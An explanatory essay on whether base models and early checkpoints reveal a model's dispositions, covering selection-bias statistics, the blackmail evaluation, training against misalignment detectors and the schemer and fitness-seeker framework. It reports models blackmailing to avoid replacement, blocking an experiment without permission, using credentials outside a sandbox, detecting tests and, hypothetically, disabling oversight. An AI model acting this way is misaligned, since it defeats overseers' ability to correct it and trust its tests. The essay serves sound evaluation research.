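# Base models and early checkpoints as evidence about an AI model's dispositions

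## Why an earlier version of a model may say more about it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use these models to build chat assistants and, increasingly, agents, which act through e-mail, code and other software. The companies train each model in several stages before releasing it, and in the later stages they reward it for behaviour they approve of.

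This makes the released model hard to judge. Users, regulators and the company want to know its dispositions, which are its tendencies to behave in certain ways across a range of situations, including ones nobody has observed yet. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it stands on the shelf. Good behaviour in tests would normally be evidence of a good disposition, but a model rewarded for approved behaviour would probably do well in tests whether or not its disposition was good. Versions of the model from before the company began to reward approved behaviour may therefore be more informative.

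### The stages of training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the usual sequence of training stages. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

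Midtraining continues the same exercise on a smaller body of more carefully selected text, often with instructions and question-answer pairs mixed in. The largest K2-Horizon model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following and records of agents at work. Developers vary a good deal in how much midtraining they do relative to pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and only 100 billion of midtraining, followed by a short stage that taught it to handle longer texts.

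What exists at the end of midtraining is the base model. It continues whatever text it receives, in whatever voice that text suggests. Post-training, the collective name for everything that comes afterwards, turns it into an assistant. Developers use some mixture of three methods here:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example conversations that show the wanted answers;
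- preference optimisation, in which it trains on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely (direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common form);
- reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries a task, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well.

The order of post-training stages varies. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained with SFT, then DPO, then RL. The K2 Team instead used RL to train five copies of their largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged the copies and finished with SFT.

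Throughout this process, developers save copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy is a checkpoint, and the sequence of checkpoints from one pretraining run to one released model is a lineage. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints for their six models, but they note that developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints. Where checkpoints are public, researchers can compare them along a lineage. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, covers 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, with one base model, one SFT version and one later version from each. Identifying a lineage takes some care, because a developer may publish two base models of the same size, only one of which is the parent of the assistant.

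### Where human approval enters

Approval first enters through the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model, called the preference model, learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to score well with it. The scores can be wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to use its preference model to pick out good answers to invented ethical dilemmas. Training on those answers worked worse than training on answers filtered by a general-purpose model, and the researchers concluded that the preference model of the time was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations.

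Developers also compare versions of a model and keep the ones they like, so the released version is one of several. The K2 Team ran evaluations throughout development and used the results to shape later data and training stages. For two of their smaller models, they started coding training from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics, because this worked better than starting from the base model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organisation METR examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

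Models are filtered one last time when the developer decides whether to release them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the tests that came before that decision, which covered weapons, hacking, harmful requests and behaviour as an agent. A model that did badly enough on them would presumably have been trained further or kept inside the company. Outsiders therefore see only models that satisfied their developers. Whether the statistical corrections for filtered samples help with this is a separate question.

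### How little a passed test can show

The difficulty can be stated precisely with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If the ratio is one, the observation does not favor either hypothesis.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose that after post-training a well-disposed model passes a certain safety test 98% of the time, and a badly disposed model passes it 95% of the time. Then a pass has the likelihood ratio

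P(pass | well disposed) / P(pass | badly disposed) = 0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.03.

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who was 90% confident in the model beforehand, which is odds of 9 to 1, ends up at about 9.3 to 1, or 90.3%. A failure would change their confidence more, because its ratio is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, which would lower it to 78%. But even the badly disposed model fails only once in twenty attempts, so the tester usually sees a pass and learns very little.

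Repetition helps if the tests are independent. A hundred independent passes at these rates would give a combined ratio of about 22. In practice, their independence is doubtful. If a badly disposed model passes because training covered this type of situation, or because something in the prompt marks it as a test, it will tend to pass all hundred for the same reason, so the hundred passes provide little more evidence than one pass.

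### Anthropic's blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers by giving each the role of "Alex", an agent with access to all of a fictional company's email. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that same day and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to protect its assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

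Later results are very different. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. How much this shows depends on how each model's blackmail rate reached zero.

Anthropic had trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of such training on the older Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to about 3%. Yet training on prompts close to the test did not improve results on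 a broader assessment held out from training. The researchers call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this. Its blackmail rate was near zero and Claude Opus 4.5's was zero, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training. The blackmail rate did not reveal this difference in their dispositions. The first model in the series to score zero, Claude Haiku 4.5, often wrote that it was in a test. In a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results from these scenarios for that reason, because it did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

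The zeros from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards deserve more weight, since Anthropic did not train those models on test-like scenarios. One of the newer methods was to train the model to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas. In experiments on Sonnet 4, this method matched the best earlier results with 3 million tokens of data instead of about 85 million, and it improved the held-out assessment. Even so, the researchers watched this same test while developing their methods, so its results could have influenced which methods they chose.

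A model that passes one test may also still misbehave in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed newer models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment to which the model had objected. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 8 of 20, though both told the team what they had done. The study deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates are little evidence about ordinary use. They do show that a model can score zero on the blackmail test and still override an operator elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on real systems, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a website and worked around a restriction on data. The cases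 found so far caused minimal harm.

Newer models may make the problem worse. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its test enclosure in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Claude Mythos 5. This may be a large improvement, but the new model also expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

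### The proposal and its premises

Kutasov and colleagues also asked what had caused the blackmail. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat, and they came to favour the explanation that, in a situation this training did not cover, the model drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. The other possibility they considered was that post-training had accidentally rewarded something like blackmail. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, before any chat training, reduced misbehaviour in the finished model. The evidence is indirect and comes from one company's small and mid-sized models, but if the explanation is right, part of the problem was already present before post-training.

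Developers already use more than the finished model's test results. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) the case against hidden misalignment draws on experience with earlier models and on the training process as well as on the alignment assessment. The proposal to study early versions adds another source of evidence, and it rests on three premises:

1. Early versions have not yet received rewards for approved behaviour.
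2. What they do therefore discriminates better between a good and a bad disposition.
3. Enough of that disposition persists through post-training to matter for the released model.

If all three hold, the gain could be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an early version passes a test 70% of the time if its disposition is good and 35% of the time if it is bad. One pass then has a ratio of 2, which is about as much evidence as 22 independent passes at the earlier ratio of 1.03. This is evidence about the early version only. How much of it carries over to the released model depends on persistence, which needs a separate calculation.

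Each premise can be false. The base model may already have learned much of what developers approve of. The K2 Team, for instance, included instruction-following examples in their pretraining data.

Even without such influence, a model's output could be weak evidence about its dispositions. A base model continues the text it is given, and if that text reads like the opening of a thriller, a blackmail letter is a reasonable continuation whatever the model's general tendencies. Both hypotheses would then predict the same letter, so the likelihood ratio would again be close to one.

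Post-training may remove a bad disposition that the base model had, in which case the early version gives a false alarm. It may also create a bad disposition that the base model lacked. If accidental rewards in post-training had caused the blackmail, a search of the base model could have found nothing wrong. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating, and checkpoints saved before the model learned to cheat this way would show no sign of it.

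## Statistical methods for samples that were selected

Outsiders who judge AI models by the released ones are using a selected sample, which lacks some cases because of the quantity they want to measure. Statisticians have long studied such samples. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018), by Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues, traces this work back to Daniel Bernoulli's 1760 study of smallpox and Francis Galton's 1897 analysis of the registered speeds of American trotting horses.

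Several methods now exist for inferring what a whole population is like from the observed cases. Each relies on an assumption about the missing cases, so its value here depends on whether that assumption is plausible for AI models. An unselected sample would make most of these assumptions unnecessary, and the proposal to study early versions of a model is partly an attempt to find such a sample.

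This section uses one invented example to illustrate all the methods. Developers have finished 1,000 models and scored each on how well disposed it is, with higher scores better. The scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reviewers release every model that scores above 0.5 and keep the rest inside the company. Outsiders see only the released models and their scores, but want to know about all 1,000.

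The example generously assumes that the score measures the disposition itself, although a real test may have a likelihood ratio close to one. It also assumes that each model is complete before the reviewers see it, which sets aside the objection that training changes models as well as choosing among them.

### Truncation, censoring and selection on a related variable

The example as it stands is a case of truncation. Every model at or below 0.5 is missing, and outsiders see 309 good models with no record of whether the developers held back 50 others or 5,000.

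Censoring loses less information. *Limited Dependent Variables* (Greene, 2010), a textbook chapter on these problems, gives the example of a survey that reports all incomes below the poverty line as if they were at the line. Suppose the developers similarly publish a list of all 1,000 models but enter every score below 0.5 as 0.5. The list's average would be about 0.70, still far from the true mean of 0. But outsiders could count the 691 models at the limit, so they would know what share pass. Several of the corrections below depend on that number.

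Reviewers may also choose which models to release by something other than the disposition score, such as a launch rating that combines each model's usefulness, running costs and test results. If they release the models with the highest ratings, the disposition score affects release only to the extent that it correlates with the rating. Real release decisions are probably closest to this case, since developers cannot observe a disposition directly and also have commercial reasons to release a model.

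### Working back from a truncated normal distribution

If the scores are normal and outsiders know the cut-off, the distortion has an exact formula. Write μ for the mean of all the models, σ for their standard deviation and c for the cut-off. The mean of the visible models is

μ + σλ(α), where α = (c − μ)/σ and λ(α) = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α)).

Here α is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Φ(α) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below α, so 1 − Φ(α) is the share of models that outsiders see. φ(α) is the height of the bell curve at α. The inverse Mills ratio, λ(α) = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α)), is the number of standard deviations by which selection raises the average.

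In the example, α is 0.5. The height of the curve there is 0.352 and the visible share is 0.309, so λ = 0.352 / 0.309 ≈ 1.14. Outsiders see about 31% of the models, and the mean score of those models is about 1.14, compared with 0 for all the models.

The visible models also vary less than the whole population. Their standard deviation is σ√(1 − δ), where δ = λ(λ − α). With these numbers, δ is about 0.73 and the visible standard deviation is about 0.52. Someone who looked only at released models would wrongly conclude that developers reliably produce well-disposed models and that their models vary little.

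Selection also makes differences between training methods look smaller. Greene shows that an effect on the whole population is multiplied by 1 − δ among the visible cases, which here leaves about 27% of it. If a change in training raised the average score of all models by 0.1, the average of the released models would rise by only about 0.03, because the change would also lift some weaker models over the cut-off.

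When reviewers choose by a launch rating, the average score shifts by ρσλ(α), where ρ is the correlation between rating and score and α is now the cut-off on the rating. If the reviewers again released the top 31%, a correlation of 0.5 would give the released models an average of 0.57. With no correlation they would average 0, so selection would not bias the average. If the correlation were −0.3, perhaps because the most useful models tended to have worse dispositions, the released models would average −0.34 and look worse than the population. Without some idea of ρ, outsiders cannot tell whether to correct the average up or down.

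To estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the models, outsiders need to run the formula backwards. They know the cut-off (0.5), the visible mean (1.14) and the visible standard deviation (0.52). The distance from the cut-off to the visible mean, divided by the visible standard deviation, is about 1.24. For a truncated normal distribution, this quotient depends only on α, and 1.24 corresponds to α = 0.5. This gives σ = 1 and μ = 0, the true values.

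This calculation is very sensitive to small errors. In a different population, with a mean of −0.72 and a standard deviation of 1.22, only 16% of models would pass the same cut-off. Those models would also average 1.14, and their standard deviation would be 0.54 instead of 0.52. With a few dozen released models, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so outsiders could not tell whether the typical finished model was mediocre or bad.

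If outsiders also know what share of models passed, they no longer have to infer α from the spread. Greene demonstrates this with a newspaper article about affluent Americans, which reported that households with incomes of at least $100,000 earned $142,000 on average and made up 2% of all households. Assuming that the logarithm of income is normally distributed, he calculated a national mean income of $25,554, compared with the official figure of about $25,000.

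That success depended on the shape of the distribution. Economists can check the shape of incomes against full records, but nobody has such records for the dispositions of AI models. Suppose developers had made another 500 models with scores clustered around −3. Almost none would pass review, so the visible sample would stay the same and the formula would still give a mean of 0, although the true mean of the 1,500 models would be −1. The formula would therefore miss a separate group of badly disposed models, which is one of the things outsiders would most like to detect for AI safety.

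A random sample of 50 from all 1,500 models would contain about 17 from the bad cluster. It would also give an estimate of the mean without any assumption about the distribution's shape.

A real review considers many scores at once, and its cut-off rule may be unknown or too complicated to describe easily. By 1931, Ronald Fisher had shown how to fit a single truncated normal variable by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of μ and σ that make the observed data most probable. According to *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*, the older methods become impractical to compute when each case has many measurements. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for normal distributions in any number of dimensions when a case is visible only if its measurements fall in a certain region.

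*Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (2019) covers the case where the statistician does not know the region from which samples were selected. Its guarantees apply when the region belongs to a specified family of shapes and contains at least a certain share of the population. According to the paper, fast computation for general regions seems unlikely unless the method exploits some regularity in the data, such as normality. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) extends the approach to distributions other than the normal.

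These results would be useful to outsiders who did not know a developer's exact release rule. They would not help with the cluster around −3, because an algorithm can extrapolate from the visible region to the hidden one only if the same family of distributions describes both.

### Heckman's two-step correction

The economist James Heckman proposed the best-known correction for selection on a related variable in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979, reprinted 2013). A standard application is to women's wages, which economists observe only for women who work. These women may differ from the others in ways that also affect what they could earn.

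Suppose outsiders know some features of all 1,000 models, such as their size, their date and whether they are agents or chat assistants. They also know which models the reviewers released, but have disposition scores only for those. The method assumes two equations. In one, a model's features and an unobserved remainder u determine whether it is released. In the other, its features and an unobserved remainder ε determine its score. If u and ε are correlated, the released models have unusual values of ε, and an ordinary regression on them gives wrong estimates.

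The correction proceeds as follows:

1. Using all 1,000 models, estimate how the features affect the probability of release, with a probit model (a regression for yes/no outcomes built on the normal distribution). This gives each model an index, t, and a release probability Φ(t). For each released model, calculate λ = φ(t)/Φ(t).
2. Using the released models only, regress the score on the features and on λ. The coefficient on λ estimates the correlation between u and ε multiplied by the standard deviation of ε.

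λ measures how surprising a model's release was. A model with a 90% chance of release has a λ of about 0.2. A model with a 10% chance has a λ of about 1.75, because it probably passed thanks to something that the recorded features do not capture. If the coefficient on λ were 0.4, the surprising model would score about 0.7 higher than its features alone predict, and the unsurprising one less than 0.1 higher. With λ in the regression, the remaining coefficients describe all models, and outsiders can use them to predict the scores of unreleased ones.

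The method assumes that u and ε are jointly normal. In practice it also needs at least one variable that affects release but does not directly affect the score. Suppose the only known feature is whether a model is an agent or a chat assistant. Then λ has one value for all agents and another for all chat assistants, so the regression cannot separate the effect of being an agent from the effect of selection. With more features, the regression can separate their effects from selection, but mainly because λ is a curved function of the features, and the shape of that curve comes from the assumption of normality.

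Honoré and Hu (2020) point out in *Selection Without Exclusion* that it is often hard to find a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. For example, a shortage of chips for running models could keep a finished model off the market whatever its disposition, but it might also have cut short the model's safety training and so affected its score.

Even with a suitable variable, the estimates can be unstable. Greene applied the method to 753 married women, of whom 428 worked. He fitted the same model by Heckman's two-step method and by maximum likelihood. The estimated correlation between the unobserved parts was −0.34 with the two-step method and −0.13 with maximum likelihood, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient of education on wages was 0.48 without any correction, 0.42 with the two-step method and 0.46 with maximum likelihood. The two methods therefore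 produced corrections of different sizes, although they shared their main assumptions.

Many safety tests have a yes/no outcome, such as whether the model attempted blackmail. Greene warns against adding λ to a regression for such outcomes, because the term is correct only for linear models. The appropriate calculation divides the probability that a case is selected and has the outcome by the probability that it is selected. He had used this approach to study credit card defaults, which a lender observes only among the applicants it accepted.

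The lender has the application forms of the people it turned down. Outsiders rarely have anything similar for unreleased models, so they usually cannot carry out the first step from their own data and would have to take the release probabilities from elsewhere or guess them. If they could instead test a random sample of finished models, released or not, an ordinary regression on that sample would be enough. They would not need to assume normality or find a variable that affects only release.

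### Weighting by the inverse probability of release

Another approach weights each visible case to represent similar cases that are missing, without modeling the scores. A case with selection probability p receives the weight 1/p. A model that had a one-in-five chance of release therefore counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar models that outsiders do not see. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and use it when they have deliberately sampled some groups more heavily than others.

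Suppose that the 1,000 models consist of 500 chat assistants, of which reviewers release 80%, and 500 agents, of which they release 20%. Outsiders test the released models and find the following:

| Kind of model | Finished | Released | Released models that behave well | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 500 | 400 | 380 | 1.25 | 475 |
| Agents | 500 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 300 |

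Of the 500 released models, 440 (88%) behave well. The weighted count is 775 of 1,000 (77.5%). The unweighted figure was too high because the sample contained too few agents, which behave worse.

If outsiders know every release probability exactly, and none is zero, the estimate is correct on average. Usually they would have to estimate the probabilities from recorded features, as in the table. They must then also assume that, among models with the same features, release is unrelated to behaviour. In the table, this would mean that the 400 unreleased agents behave well as often as the 100 released ones. If reviewers kept those 400 back because they behaved badly, the true figure is lower than 77.5%, and outsiders could not tell this from the visible data.

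The method fails when some cases could never be selected. In the running example, any model with a score of 0.5 or less has a release probability of zero. Its weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and there is no visible model to give that weight to. Giving more weight to a model that scores 0.6 does not help, because it still scores 0.6. A firm rule against releasing models that fail a safety test is good practice, but it means this method cannot estimate how often developers produce such models.

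Very small release probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. If models of some type had a 0.1% chance of release and one of them got through, it would count as 1,000 models, and the estimate would depend on how that one model behaved. A random sample of unreleased models would give the missing types some chance of being included, so weighting could then account for them.

### Manski's bounds

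The methods so far all arrive at a single number by assuming something about why cases are missing or how they are distributed. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1989) shows that if the outcome has known limits, one can get a range without assuming anything about selection.

For a yes/no outcome the calculation is simple. The share of all models that behave well is

(share visible × share of visible models that behave well) + (share hidden × share of hidden models that behave well).

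The only unknown is the last term, which must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that outsiders see 20% of all finished models and that 95% of those behave well. The share of all finished models that behave well is then at least 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%, if none of the hidden models do, and at most 19% + 80% = 99%, if all of them do.

The width of the range equals the hidden share, here 80 percentage points, regardless of how well the visible models behave. If every released model had passed, the range would still be 80 points wide, from 20% to 100%. Improving released models therefore does not reduce this uncertainty about the models that developers hold back.

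The bounds can still be useful when fewer cases are missing. In an earlier version of the article, Manski (1988) applied them to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and found only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 (33%) had a home. Without any assumption about the other 42, the rate for all 106 lies between 20% and 59%. The researchers also interviewed 31 women and found 14 of them again, of whom 3 had a home, so the range for women is 10% to 65%. These ranges don't include the additional uncertainty from such small samples.

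The method requires outsiders to know what share of models is hidden, which they don't know in a truncated sample. As the possible number of unreleased models grows, the lower bound falls towards zero. The method also requires an outcome with limits. A disposition score could in principle be arbitrarily low, so the mean score of all models has no lower bound. Manski shows that one can still bound the share of cases on either side of a chosen value. In the running example, all the visible models score above 0, so if outsiders know that they see 31% of the total, they can conclude that between 31% and 100% of all models score above 0, a range that includes the true figure of 50%.

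Additional assumptions can narrow such ranges without reducing them to a single number. Honoré and Hu studied the difference between two groups when selection affects both, which for AI could be the difference between two training methods. They kept the structure of Heckman's model but dropped the assumption of normality and did not require a variable that affects only selection. In one constructed example, the true difference was 1, and 69% of one group and 93% of the other were visible. An existing method, which assumed only that anyone visible in the first group would also have been visible in the second, gave a range of 0.39 to 1.24. Their method gave a range of 0.63 to 1.00 because it also assumed that the unobserved influences are independent of group membership and that the difference is the same for every case. That last assumption may be hard to defend for AI, where the same training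 method could affect small and large models differently.

A random sample of the hidden models would narrow the range much further. Suppose again that outsiders see 200 of 1,000 models and 190 of those behave well. The developer then lets them test 50 models drawn at random from the 800 hidden ones, and 30 of the 50 behave well. The estimate for all 1,000 becomes 19% + (80% × 0.6) = 67%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the range shrinks from 80 points to about 22. This works only if the draw is random. If the developer chose the 50 models, outsiders would learn nothing about the other 750, and the range would still run from 22% to 97%.

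## Training that changes a model instead of choosing among models

The corrections for selected samples assume that a developer finishes a model, tests it, and only then decides whether to release it. This sometimes happens. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests found the model worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable at explaining what it had done. A sample of OpenAI's released models would therefore exclude it.

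OpenAI kept the model, though. It plans to find out what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6. If one of those versions passes its tests and is released, it may be an altered form of the model that failed. It would then make little sense to count the two as separate members of a population.

Post-training generally changes a model through gradient training. The developer starts from the base model and adjusts its weights in many small steps, each calculated to make approved answers a little more likely. The base model is therefore an earlier version of the same model, not a finished candidate that reviewers rejected.

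Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 170 before taking a drug. If the drug lowers everyone's pressure by about 30, this patient's pressure will still be higher than most others', so the first reading remains useful. If the drug brings everyone to 120, the first reading is no longer informative about the patient's current pressure. The first reading is useful only to the extent that the later pressure depends on the earlier one. The correction formulas do not apply, because there is no cut-off and no hidden share of patients. Similarly, a random sample of base models could not replace a random sample of withheld models, because it would show only what models are like before further training.

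### Whether gradient training amounts to a choice

Some researchers have argued that gradient training is closer to selection than it looks. One could in principle produce a neural network by selection alone, drawing all its weights at random again and again until a network fits the training data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared this procedure with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form of gradient training, and found that, to a first approximation, the two tend to produce the same networks.

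Later work is more cautious. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say the strict version of the claim is probably false for real networks, but they endorse a weaker version, in which training reaches different regions of good solutions in proportion to their size. They also estimate that the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a very small language model, at random is about one in a number with 360 million zeros. Random sampling is therefore not a practical way to make a language model, and the comparison can only concern which networks training tends to produce.

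*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested the idea on small image classifiers with 30, 300 or 600 training images. The advantage of gradient training over random choice generally shrank as the number of images grew. This could explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since the ones that found random choice much worse used at most 32 training examples.

Even if the resemblance holds for large language models, the base model still isn't a sample from the discarded cases. Those would be networks with random weights, almost none of which could write a sentence. The experiments also measured accuracy on images, which may be a poor guide to dispositions.

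Post-training does involve selection among a model's answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a formal account of this. Let π be the share of a base model's answers to a prompt that are misaligned, meaning that they go against what the developer intends. The developer draws k answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score is unrelated to misalignment, the kept answer is misaligned with probability π. If misaligned answers always score higher, the probability rises to 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ, which is 34% when π is 10% and k is 4. If they always score lower, it falls to πᵏ, which is 0.01% for the same values.

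A developer who then trains the model on the kept answers makes it more likely to produce similar ones. At least at the start, the kept answers are selected by score from those the base model produces, which is one reason to expect the base model's tendencies to matter later.

### MacDermott's example

The practical difference between choosing and altering is clearest in an example from MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. A developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, and 90% of them produce misaligned models. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, each trained with a random idea from the list, the expected results are:

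| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 |

Suppose the developer trains a model, discards it if it fails, and tries another idea until one passes. The model that finally passes is a random draw from the 18 passing models, 9 of which are aligned, so it has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer has to train between five and six on average.

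Now suppose the developer instead penalizes the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a misaligned model that passes, and likewise for aligned models. A small change to the weights is then enough to make a failing model pass without changing its disposition. If training always makes that small change, all 100 models pass and 10 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is still 10%.

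He compares this with two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test candidates by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice asks passers-by without warning, so whoever succeeds probably speaks French. Bob advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, so people who don't speak French look up the translation.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule and the stated numbers, but the 10% does not, and MacDermott says only that it is probably right. A failing model is close to a misaligned model that passes, so training could easily turn one into the other, but it might instead make the failing model aligned. Suppose training makes a share h of the 81 misaligned failures aligned and only teaches the rest to pass. There would then be 10 + 81h aligned models, which reaches 50 when h is about 0.49. Training on the test would therefore give better odds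 of an aligned model than using the test to choose one if it aligned more than about half of the failures. Every model would pass whether or not training reached that threshold, so a pass would not help anyone find out if it had.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, explains this using prior odds and likelihood ratios. Using the test to choose among models leaves the prior odds of alignment at 1 to 9 and keeps the test's full likelihood ratio of 9. Training on the test may raise the prior odds but lower the likelihood ratio, so neither strategy is always better.

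The reply also suggests that a weak model early in training may be less able to fake a test than the finished one, so a developer might do better by testing and discarding models early. This is a conjecture supported by an analogy with children and adults, but it is a reason to examine early checkpoints whether or not the base model is a selected sample.

Both authors discuss how far the 50% depends on favourable assumptions. If only 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass, a passing model would have about a 2% chance of being aligned. The ideas on the list may also succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of them work and that none do, so the average is still 10%. In the better case, 18 aligned and 8 misaligned models out of 100 would pass, so a passing model would have a 69% chance of being aligned. In the worse case, no passing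 model would be aligned. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will get a model in either case, so that model's overall chance of being aligned is only about 35%.

Experiments can partly show whether later training repairs a model or only hides the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training is known to cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They then trained the model on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and its rate of misaligned answers to standard questions fell almost to zero. When a prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, so most of the fault had apparently gone.

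The results were worse when the researchers mixed both kinds of data in one round of training. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the coding prompt raised the rate to 22.3%. The researchers didn't train against the test itself in either experiment, so the results don't show whether MacDermott's second figure is right. But they show that two models with similar scores on a standard test can differ greatly in how much of a fault remains.

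### The behavioural selection model

Even without any test to cheat, a developer can usually reward only what a model does, and different motivations can lead to the same behaviour. Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model is an attempt to work out which motivations training would favour. It defines a motivation as a pattern in the AI's processing that influences its actions. If those actions earn reward, training strengthens whatever produced them, so the pattern gains influence over later behaviour. The patterns that remain at release should therefore be ones that led to actions that helped preserve them.

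Mallen (2026), in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, describes three families of motivation that would do about equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something close to it, such as being the version that the developer deploys.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal and seek reward because it will bring them into deployment, where they can pursue that goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as flattering the user or writing code that returns the expected answers to known tests, which together happen to earn high reward.

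All three would exploit a badly written programming test in training, but they could behave very differently after release. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen's later note, gives disabling oversight systems as an example of what a schemer might do, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy far from anything it encountered in training.

The training record is therefore about equally likely under each of these hypotheses. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) expresses a similar idea by defining a training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received. Something other than the rewards must determine which of these goals the agent ends up with.

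Mallen calls these other influences "implicit priors". One is simplicity. A single goal that applies everywhere might be reinforced in more situations than a narrow drive, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also needs to work out that reward serves its long-term goal, and to check whether seeking reward is still the best plan. If training never requires that extra reasoning, the model might lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

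Another influence is how common each pattern was before reinforcement learning began, which the base model could provide evidence about. Suppose pattern A drives 10% of a model's attempts at a task and pattern B drives 1%. In a simple model of selection, each round of training multiplies a pattern's share in proportion to its reward. If A and B earn the same reward, A stays ten times as common as B however long training lasts. If B earns 10% more than A in every round, B overtakes A after 25 rounds. So the starting shares matter most when the patterns earn equal rewards, and a small but steady difference in reward can outweigh them.

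The post *Physics of RL* presents a more elaborate model of this kind that includes the variety of training tasks. It assumes that reasoning about reward starts out rare but useful, and that it transfers between tasks while narrower skills hardly do. Under these assumptions, reward-seeking takes over once the tasks are varied enough, and the rarer it was at the start, the more varied they must be. No experiment has yet confirmed the equations, and the post describes several of their assumptions as unrealistic, such as classifying every attempt as either reward-seeking or not.

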